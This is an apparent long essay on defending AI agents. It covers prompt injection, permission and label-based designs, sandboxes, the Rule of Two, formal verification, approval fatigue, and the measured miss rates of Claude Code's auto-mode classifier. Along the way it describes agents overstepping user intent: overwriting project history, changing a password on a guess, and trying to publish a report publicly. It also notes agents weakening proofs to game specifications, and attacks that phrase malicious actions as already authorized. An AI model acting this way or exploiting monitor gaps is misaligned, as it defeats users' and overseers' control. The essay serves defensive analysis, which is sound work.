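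Progent does not stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task requires. If the architect asked for replies based on her project files, the assistant needs permission to search those files and to write to the stranger. Progent would allow a reply with the contract's text pasted into it, because its rules cover the tool and its arguments, not where the text came from. FIDES would block that reply if the contract's label was correct. Progent also does not block misleading text, such as a false summary for the architect to read. But its rules are fairly easy to add to an existing agent, since the check sits between the agent and its tools.

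*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and that hostile tool results may cause the update mechanism to relax those policies. Requiring a person to approve each change prevents this only if that person sometimes rejects one.

### An independent test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle, published a reproduction. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both agent and policy writer. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, combined them with every attack and ran the study three times. The average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%.

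They also wrote an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against this particular defense. It described the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorized, to try to get the policy writer to allow it. This attack succeeded in only 2.6% of cases, less often than the ordinary attack. The gentler wording probably made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense.

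The researchers give several more reasons for calling the result a single data point. They tested one weak model and one handmade attack. They did not try an attack optimized with access to the model's internals, or one that uses only tools the policy already allows, which Progent's design does not prevent. In the workplace setting, the model ignored every injection even without protection, so the comparison effectively rests on the banking and Slack settings. The defense also hurt performance much more here than in the original study. Task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

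Most of the published figures for these designs come from fixed collections of attacks, the same kind of test that made filters and specially trained models look strong until attackers adapted. These designs may hold up better because they enforce rules in ordinary code, which won't send a forbidden email no matter how an attacker words the request, while the right wording can fool a filter. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit, or corrupt the labels or the policy. Still, nobody has tested these designs as thoroughly as researchers tested the filters.

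### Sandboxing

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend running every agent in a *sandbox* (a sealed environment, such as the coding agent's container) where possible, in addition to any other design. In one of their examples, an agent writes and runs code to analyze a company's databases, and a sandbox protects the surrounding systems without making the agent less useful.

A sandbox can't block access to the architect's files and email, because the assistant needs both to do its job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) observes that if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked assistant can send out private data in a plausible-looking message. The sandbox would stop the stranger's text from installing a program on the architect's computer, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from emailing out the contract.

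Sandboxes are much more valuable for agents that work through a command line. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the agent has a single tool that runs one command per turn, so it uses the same tool to read a file, install a package or contact a server. Per-tool rules offer little protection there, because a rule that allows the tool allows nearly everything. The benchmark's attacks include stealing login keys and creating administrator accounts, and they succeeded in 19.6% of cases on average across 19 models. A sandbox that contains no keys and blocks unknown servers would make many such attacks harmless, whatever command the agent ran.

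### The Rule of Two

Most developers won't build a label-tracking planner, and some want a rule they can apply at a whiteboard. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave them one for data theft: an agent is dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, extends the idea to other kinds of damage. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

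- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

The architect's assistant has all three. Without A, it would read email only from trusted senders, so the stranger's message would never reach the model. Without B, it could answer the stranger but would have no contract to send. Without C, it would write only to trusted recipients, or the architect would check each draft. Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session if the change blocks the attack's path. For instance, an agent could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

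Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked the rule but soon noticed a flaw in Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrusted input combined with the power to change things. An agent with that pair can do harm even if it has no private data. Even without access to her files, the architect's assistant could send all her clients a message, written by the stranger, that gives new bank details for her invoices.

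Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not only private data. An agent without B may change things freely, but only things that don't matter, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the diagram from "safe" to "lower risk". On this reading, the architect's outgoing mail is a sensitive system, so the assistant still has B after it loses access to her files. The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply, because developers must still recognize everything an attacker could misuse, which was already the difficult part before the rule existed.

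The rule is also hard to satisfy. A coding agent that reads public bug reports and edits a company's code has all three properties, so it needs supervision. Meta's example of a fast internal coding agent has B and C but avoids A by using a filter that admits only data from approved authors. That agent could not read a customer's bug report until someone had cleared it.

### Autonomy as a measure of the cost

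*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparison of task completion rates, which makes contained agents such as those using FIDES look less capable, is unfair. In these tests, the protected agent gets no human help, while the unprotected agent takes every consequential action freely, although a careful company would make a person approve each one. The paper therefore counts human interventions, such as these approvals, in two measures. TCR@*k* is the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* interventions per task. The other measure is the total number of interventions on the tasks it completes.

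Using OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, a basic agent that needs approval for every consequential action required 48.2 interventions on average over the benchmark. Adding labels, and requiring approval only when a call failed the policy, reduced this to 32.4 with the same completion rate. FIDES needed 18.8. The researchers, most of them from the Microsoft group behind FIDES, then built an agent called Prudentia, whose planner knows the labels and the policies and tries to avoid violations. These are the shares of tasks that each agent completed with no intervention at all:

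| Agent (o3-mini) | TCR@0 |
|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Part of Prudentia's advantage comes from *endorsement*. If an email contains ten things to do, the user can declare the whole email trusted once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves effort but concentrates the risk in one decision. If the architect endorses the supposed lawyer's email after a quick look, any instruction hidden in it becomes trusted too, and the checks will let it trigger actions she never sees.

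The experiments involved no real users. The researchers assumed that a user would approve the necessary steps and stop the malicious ones, so the figures measure how often the software would interrupt someone, not how well that person would decide. They do show that security and autonomy need not conflict. A label-based agent can work more independently than one that stops before every important action, though it still completes fewer tasks than one that runs unsupervised.

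### The planner is a trusted component

These label-based designs treat the data as untrusted but the planning model as trusted. Costa and colleagues list the language model among the trusted parts of the system, along with the user's messages and the tool descriptions. Kolluri and colleagues also assume the planner is trusted, and put hallucinations and misread tasks outside the scope of their work. The "deterministic" security FIDES offers is a guarantee that untrusted text will not steer a consequential action in a way the policy forbids. It doesn't cover the planner's own mistakes.

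A model's output gets the joined label of everything the model has read. The model has no label of its own, so it is implicitly treated as trusted. A planner that has read only trusted data therefore produces actions labeled trusted, even if it is careless or someone has tampered with it. A designer could label the planner untrusted (U), but then every action would be untrusted and the agent could do nothing consequential without approval.

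Suppose the architect next asks the assistant to send the contract to Ruiz, her lawyer, but the planner picks a builder named Ruiz who is also in her address book. No untrusted text was involved, so the action carries the label T. The rule about permitted readers might still block the email. But in Kolluri and colleagues' experiments, a tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of the two basic rules, on the theory that a decision made in a trusted context is intentional. The label T satisfies the other rule, so the builder gets the contract.

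Something similar happened in the tests of FIDES. One banking task told the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The subject line would have shown whether a transaction was suspicious, but FIDES hid it in a variable because it was untrusted. Without looking at it, GPT-4o judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was high, and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the agent had broken no policy, since the planner had seen only trusted data. Costa and colleagues attribute the result to an incorrect decision by the model.

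Labels deal with hijacking but leave most of the other three reasons for distrusting a model unaddressed. They may help with a backdoor whose trigger arrives in an email, because the planner never reads the email, but not with one triggered by a date or by a phrase in the user's request. Sandboxes and per-call rules cover more, because limits on access work whatever causes the failure. A rule that allows mail only to the lawyer's address would stop the message to the builder. In Progent, though, a language model usually writes that rule, and that model might also confuse the two Ruizes.

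This also limits how much human attention can be saved. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that label checks can replace a person's approval only where that approval is meant to stop attacks. Approving an important email before it goes out may also be the architect's only chance to notice that it is addressed to the wrong Ruiz.

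## How well does checking the output work?

The architect's email to the wrong Ruiz would do no harm if something caught the mistake before the message went out. Software can use an untrusted component's output as long as a reliable check comes before that output takes effect. The checker might be a person, a second model or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. A proof checker almost never passes a bad proof, but few of the things agents do can be stated as theorems. People and models can check nearly anything, but they make many more mistakes.

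### Code that carries its own proof

The idea of proving untrusted code safe is older than language models. Applications sometimes run a small program inside the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the whole machine. One example is a packet filter, which picks out the network messages an application needs. Running the filter in the kernel is fast, but a faulty or malicious filter could crash the machine. One common solution was to write filters in a restricted language and have the kernel check each memory access as the filter ran, but these checks made the filters slow.

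Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the supplier of the filter should prove it safe in advance. The following year Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the method in more detail:

1. The kernel's developers publish a safety policy. It states what each machine instruction may do, what the filter can count on when it starts and what must hold when it finishes.
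2. A simple algorithm goes through the filter's instructions and produces a logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula is true, the filter obeys the policy.
3. The supplier finds a proof of the formula and delivers it with the filter.
4. The kernel works out the formula again from the code it received and checks the proof against it. If the proof is valid, the kernel can run the filter any number of times without further checks.

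Suppose the kernel guarantees that every packet has at least 64 bytes, numbered from 0, and the filter reads byte 12. The formula is then "for every packet length *n*, if *n* ≥ 64, then 12 < *n*", which is true and takes one line to prove. If the filter read byte 80 instead, the formula would require 80 < *n* whenever *n* ≥ 64. That is false for a packet of 64 bytes, so no valid proof could exist. Real programs produce much longer formulas, but checking the proof is still mechanical. If a program has loops, the supplier must also state what stays true on each pass.

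The check works even if the supplier is incompetent or hostile. If an attacker alters the code, the formula usually changes and the old proof fails, and any altered code that still passes also obeys the policy. Necula contrasts this with a digital signature, which shows who produced the code, but even trusted people make mistakes. The kernel's developers need to trust only the policy and the checker, and a basic checker takes a couple of pages of code, which is small enough for the kind of complete verification Anderson wanted for a reference monitor. Necula's hand-written filters also ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the usual restricted language.

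Producing the proofs was the obstacle. Necula doubted that his method of finding them would work for programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would one day generate them. Language models have turned out to be good at writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates while writing one, because the checker will reject the invalid proof and the model has to try again, which wastes only computing time.

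### Proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest test of this idea so far, a project with the verification company Theorem. The project began with fuzz tests, which run software on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source libraries. A fuzz test can run for years without trying the one input that causes a crash, but a proof covers every input.

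The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into theorems, and Claude wrote the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 fuzz tests across 123 libraries. They show that each compiled program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). The small core of Rocq, an established proof checker, verified each proof. The work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. People won't read them, and don't need to, because Rocq has checked them.

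Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In some cases it patched the code before proving it safe, so those proofs don't cover the unpatched copies people had already installed.

The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of a computer, where a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in runs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. It doesn't cover bugs that depend on multiple threads, libraries loaded while the program runs or faulty hardware. Most servers use x86 processors instead. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents the first published proof that covers an ordinary x86 Linux program from start to finish, and notes that x86 is considerably harder to model. Both projects verify compiled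 code, so their guarantees don't depend on a bug-free compiler.

These limits will probably shrink with more work. A more lasting limit is that "exits normally" is a weak property, which even a program that ignored its input and quit at once would satisfy. The photo editor from the running example could have such a proof and still save the wrong picture. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unstated rules of how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. For example, a login page with a bug that makes it accept any password doesn't crash.

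Stronger properties can be proved when someone has written down what the software should do. OpenNET reports that, as part of the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. Most of what a coding agent writes has no such standard.

### When the specification is wrong

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain that a proof checker can't establish whether the mathematical model matches the real program, or whether the specification, the statement to be proved, matches what people want. If a language model writes the mathematical model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, a valid proof may be very little evidence that the program does what people want.

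In one example, researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false claim to put into formal language: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system wrote a theorem that looked like a faithful translation, but it declared *x* to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable, and a checker would rightly have accepted the proof.

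AI-written formal statements often pass the checking software without matching what they were meant to express. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent formalized graduate-level mathematics. The software could process 89.5% of its statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In a test on real systems, AI-written specifications scored close to 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the actual code. When researchers used language models to judge AI-written program specifications, the models missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Training can make this worse, because an agent rewarded for finishing a proof may learn to weaken the theorem until it is easy to prove, which is a form of specification gaming.

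The 123-library project avoided much of this problem. Its theorems came from existing fuzz tests and were about compiled code rather than a model's paraphrase of it, so Claude had little room to choose something easier to prove. However, the theorems covered only what fuzz tests check.

In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) tested how well verified code withstands attack. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression library, and proved its main functions correct in the proof language Lean. One theorem showed that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A Claude agent attacked the code over a weekend, with the proofs and documentation removed and without being told that anyone had verified it. After 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code.

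It did find two bugs elsewhere. The part of the library that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had verified, ran out of memory on a 156-byte file labeled as holding several exabytes. The second bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on, and it affected every version of Lean 4. In security terms, the runtime was a trusted component that turned out to be less trustworthy than the program built on it. Also, the theorem about compressing and decompressing by itself covers only files that the library compressed, and an attacker would send one that it didn't.

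Engineers can test a specification by running it. Anthropic's project also produced a Python interpreter with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. To check the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases. This check was possible because a standard interpreter already existed. When there is nothing to compare against, someone has to read the specification and decide whether it is right. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that this was harder than writing the proofs. The team spent most of its time revising Claude's definitions until a human auditor could follow them.

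Nobody could write the specification for most of an agent's tool calls. If a developer says "cancel my job" and three jobs are running under similar names, no proof can establish which one the developer meant, so the usual solution is to ask.

### People at the permission prompt

A coding agent that asks permission shows the developer each command before running it, and the developer approves or refuses it. The person checking therefore knows what the task is for. The weakness is *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention when they must approve many mostly harmless requests.

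Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That alone is weak evidence that they approve out of fatigue, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful person would approve them too. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They evidently read the plans, although many may reject a plan because they wanted something different, not because it was dangerous. The settings users choose are better evidence. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

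To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. An outside research vendor recruited them for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's action classifier.

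The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the reverse happened. The other two numbers in this table follow from those totals:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

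Having a person review the commands that the classifier let through would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 5% of those commands, compared with 13.6% of commands overall. Some commands presumably looked harmless, so both the testers and the classifier missed them.

Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but it may not account for all of it. Testers who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner, so the late group may contain more careless people.

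Developers probably do better in real life than the testers did. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not in their own codebases, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. They also knew less about what normal commands looked like there. It is unclear how much these differences matter, but even if real developers caught three times as many as the testers, they would still catch fewer than half as many as the classifier did.

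The experiment also measures only one kind of error. A checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The published results don't include how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked, though a separate test gives some idea for the classifier. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default.

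Even with these caveats, the result is a problem for designs that send their hardest cases to a person. Kolluri and colleagues, for example, assume in their figures for label-based agents that the user stops every malicious step, which someone who has already approved fifty requests that day probably won't do. Their agent Prudentia may still be an improvement because it requests approval less often. But reducing the number of prompts can't fully solve the problem, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start of a session.

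### Reviewing finished code

Developers also check an agent's work later, when it submits a finished change for someone to merge into the project (a pull request). Reviewing a pull request is a larger and rarer decision than approving a command, so approval fatigue might be milder.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public projects during 2025. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews. The researchers put each person's reviews in order, divided them into ten equal groups from first to last, and pooled the groups across reviewers. These are the results for the earliest and latest groups:

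| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approvals rose by about half, and comments fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

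This pattern could come from reviewers who stopped looking carefully or from better code. The companies behind these agents updated them during 2025, and if the agents' code changes then contained fewer faults, reviewers were right to approve more of them and had less to comment on. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the code's quality, so they cannot rule this out.

They offer several arguments that attention declined. The first is that reviewers in the same projects did not become more lenient toward changes written by humans. In January 2025 they approved 37.8% of human changes and 30.7% of agents' changes. By June the rate for human changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. This shows that something specific to agents changed, but the agents getting better would have the same effect.

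A second argument compares the effect of a reviewer's experience with the effect of the date. If the agents were improving, approvals should rise over time, whoever was reviewing. In the researchers' statistical model, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had already done and hardly at all with the date. This is better evidence, but it isn't decisive, because each person's review count also rises over time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent, which would improve the code they saw even if the agent hadn't improved.

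Yu and colleagues rely most on the finding that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that someone who had merely gained confidence would approve more but inspect as closely as before. This seems to be their weakest argument, because a comment usually points out a problem, so a reviewer who reads every line of a good change may write nothing. Time spent reading would be a better measure of attention, but the data only include how long a pull request waited for review. The median wait rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which probably reflects a growing backlog.

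The study therefore shows that reviewers became more lenient toward agents, but not that they were wrong to. Its results are also less bleak than those for permission prompts, since even the latest group approved fewer than half of the changes outright. Still, a rising approval rate may reflect more lenient reviewers rather than a better agent, which is a problem for a company that counts accepted changes as evidence that an agent deserves more freedom.

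### A classifier in place of the person

An action classifier allows or blocks actions, as a person does at the permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version released in March 2026, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many tool calls skip the classifier because fixed rules allow tools that only read or search, as well as edits to files inside the project, which version control makes easy to inspect and undo. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

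The check works in two stages. First, the model answers with one word, block or allow, under instructions to lean toward blocking. Most calls pass at this stage, which keeps the system fast and its compute use low. If the answer is block, the model reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before giving a final answer.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't justify a bad action by claiming, for instance, that the user approved it earlier. It also removes the results of tool calls, where planted instructions usually arrive. Suppose instructions in a bug report lead the photo editor company's agent to send a file of passwords to an outside website "for validation". The classifier receives only the user's request to fix a crash and the agent's command to send the passwords, and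 that mismatch is enough for it to block the command.

If an agent tries to delete a job whose name the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up, because the material that would show this has been removed from its input. Anthropic accepted this limitation, partly because the classifier was worse at catching overreach in tests when that material was included.

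The classifier follows written rules about what to block. It has more than twenty by default, including rules against destroying data, switching off logs, using credentials the agent happened to find and skipping a review before changing shared systems. A user's request can authorize an action, but only if it covers that action. For example, a request to clean up old branches does not authorize the agent to delete a whole set of branches on the shared server.

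When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must stop and a person takes over. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends. A false alarm therefore usually adds one attempt rather than ending the task.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff's agents, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

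| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but also some correct ones. Anthropic could have kept the miss rate for overreach below 7% by using only the first stage, but the classifier would have interrupted about one harmless call in twelve. Users frustrated by the interruptions might have turned auto mode off and run the agent with no checks.

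Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from things that Claude really tried to do. But it reflects only about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had permitted it. For example, if a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request and the agent overwrote the project's history, the classifier would identify the overwriting as destructive but accept the vague request as consent. Changes to the classifier's instructions did not fix this without doing more harm than good elsewhere. The user would know at once what the request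 meant if they read the prompt.

In a later two-week pilot described by Anthropic, the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier by inserting artificial harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This combined figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because it includes the attacks Anthropic used to make the changes. The result on the unseen set is better evidence that the changes work more generally.

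The 17% figure from March and the 7% figure from August don't show a decline, because the first covers Claude's own overreach and the second covers attacks that Apollo designed. Neither figure gives the rate for ordinary use, where most dangerous actions may be easier or harder to recognize than the ones in these tests.

The only comparison from ordinary use is limited to coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Anthropic examined these sessions from May to June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every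 level of severity tested.

However, users chose their own mode. People who handle live databases may prefer to approve each step themselves, in which case manual sessions would contain more serious accidents even if manual approval worked better. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that 24 in every 10,000 sessions caused serious harm in both modes, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 of them in auto mode and only 381 with manual approval. The rates among flagged sessions would then be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Nothing suggests this happened, but it is consistent with the published figures. The experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence because the people and the classifier judged the same commands.

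### Does a classifier only move the trust?

The agent's harmful actions now get through whenever the classifier fails, so the classifier has become a trusted component. It is also a language model, with the same basic weaknesses as the agent, and nobody can verify it the way a kernel's developers can verify a proof checker that is a few pages long. If both models come from one company and learned from similar data, they may share misunderstandings, and the classifier would then approve the mistakes the agent is most likely to make. The published tests provide some evidence of this, but it isn't conclusive. The classifier missed 11% of the commands that the research vendor inserted and 17% of the actions that Claude had come up with, but Claude's actions may have been subtler, and the versions of the classifier may have differed.

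The best argument for this arrangement is that the classifier has a much narrower job than the agent. A coding agent can write any program, and an expert may need hours to judge the result. The classifier only makes one judgment about one action, so testers can collect thousands of actions with known answers, count its false positives and false negatives, fix it and count again, as Apollo and Anthropic did. They don't change the agent in the process. The classifier also has fewer ways to go wrong, because it has no tools and never reads the web pages and bug reports where attackers plant instructions.

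This is a good reason to trust the classifier more than the agent, but it has limits. The classifier only has to decide whether the user authorized the action, and it failed most often at that decision. A narrow task also doesn't keep attackers from adapting, as Rehberger's attack on auto mode showed. An attacker's words may reach the classifier inside a tool call, such as in a comment in a script that the hijacked agent tries to run.

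The classifier doesn't check edits inside the project, so it would not stop the coding agent from adding a vulnerability to the photo editor's export function. Catching it depends on the tests and on whoever reviews the pull request.

Anthropic's advice reflects these limits. In March it wrote that auto mode was no replacement for "careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still recommended that people review such changes themselves. This advice makes sense for a person who stops to examine one important command, which is different from approving dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Anthropic has also taken some decisions about consent away from the classifier. Its rules now forbid sending code or passwords to outsiders even when the user seems to have asked for it, so a user who wants this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This prevents the classifier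 from mistaking a vague request for permission, but it still has to recognize that a command would send the data out.

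## What is the case for treating models as collaborators?

People who want to treat models as collaborators argue that useful work consists largely of decisions nobody has listed, and that a model that understands the purpose of a job can make many of them well. They add that checking every decision would use up the time the agent was supposed to save. Anthropic could ban auto mode from sending passwords to outsiders because engineers can name that act in advance and it is almost always wrong, but most of an agent's decisions aren't like that.

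### Decisions that no rule lists

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gives a good example of a decision left to someone's discretion. A parent sends a child to mail a letter at the corner. A reader of her draft had suggested that this errand left the child no discretion, but Baier replied that in Washington on Inauguration Day, the child would have found the mailbox sealed for security. Although nobody mentioned sealed mailboxes, the parent trusts the child to bring the letter home rather than leave it on the mailbox ledge or wander too far looking for another mailbox.

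Coding agents often find that the intended way to deliver their work doesn't work. At Anthropic, a failed upload led Claude to try publishing a report on a public site. The attempt was blocked, but Claude still had to find a safer route for the report or ask where it should go.

Users already leave many decisions to the agent. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude classified the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session had about four user messages, each of which set off about ten actions. Someone who approved every action would face around forty requests per session, or fewer if the software let the agent read files freely. The users who seemed to know their subject best delegated the most, with each message setting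 off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

An agent that knows the purpose of a task can also notice a bad instruction. Suppose a developer at the photo editor company tells the coding agent to delete an old export function because nothing uses it, and the agent finds that the print dialog still calls it. A reference monitor would allow the deletion because the developer authorized it. An agent that understands the developer wants a working editor can mention the print dialog and ask whether to proceed. It can do this only if it can read the relevant material, which some of the protective designs prevent. FIDES, for example, hid the subject line that its planner needed to judge a bank transaction.

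Anthropic reasons similarly about training. *Claude's constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, contrasts clear rules with good judgment applied in context. The company prefers judgment because models in novel situations must apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules", as quoted in Fortune (2026). The constitution also warns that training on a narrow rule can teach a model the wrong lesson. As Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* recounts, a model trained always to recommend professional help might come to see itself as caring more about "bureaucratic box-ticking" than about the person it is helping. This argument is about what a model learns from rules during training. It isn't an objection to rules that ordinary code enforces outside the model, so a company can accept it and still keep its publishing keys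 off the agent's machine.

An attacker can exploit an agent's discretion. An agent that departs from its literal instructions to serve their purpose may believe a stranger who supplies a false purpose, such as a bug report claiming that the maintainers need a password file to reproduce the crash. Baier saw the same problem among people, since anyone with discretion can abuse it and pass off the abuse as an honest judgment. She thought the benefit of discretion could not be separated from this danger.

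Much of the benefit comes from work that continues while nobody is watching. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has pull requests ready to review by morning. If such an agent needed a person's permission at 1 a.m., it would sit idle for the rest of the night.

### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines what people do as they get used to an agent. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions behind them turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

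Anthropic's researchers think that users change how they supervise the agent with experience. Beginners approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for part of the pattern. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some beginners may not yet have changed the setting, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The figures also cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start.

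The interruptions are weak evidence about security. People most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was that the agent was about to do something dangerous. Interrupting also can't undo an action such as sending an email. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls by agents built on its models are irreversible, but at that rate an agent that made forty tool calls per session would do something irreversible about every third session.

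Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague request, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. This is fairly good evidence that a model can partly supervise itself. But Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, as Anthropic concedes, and a hijacked agent may not stop at all.

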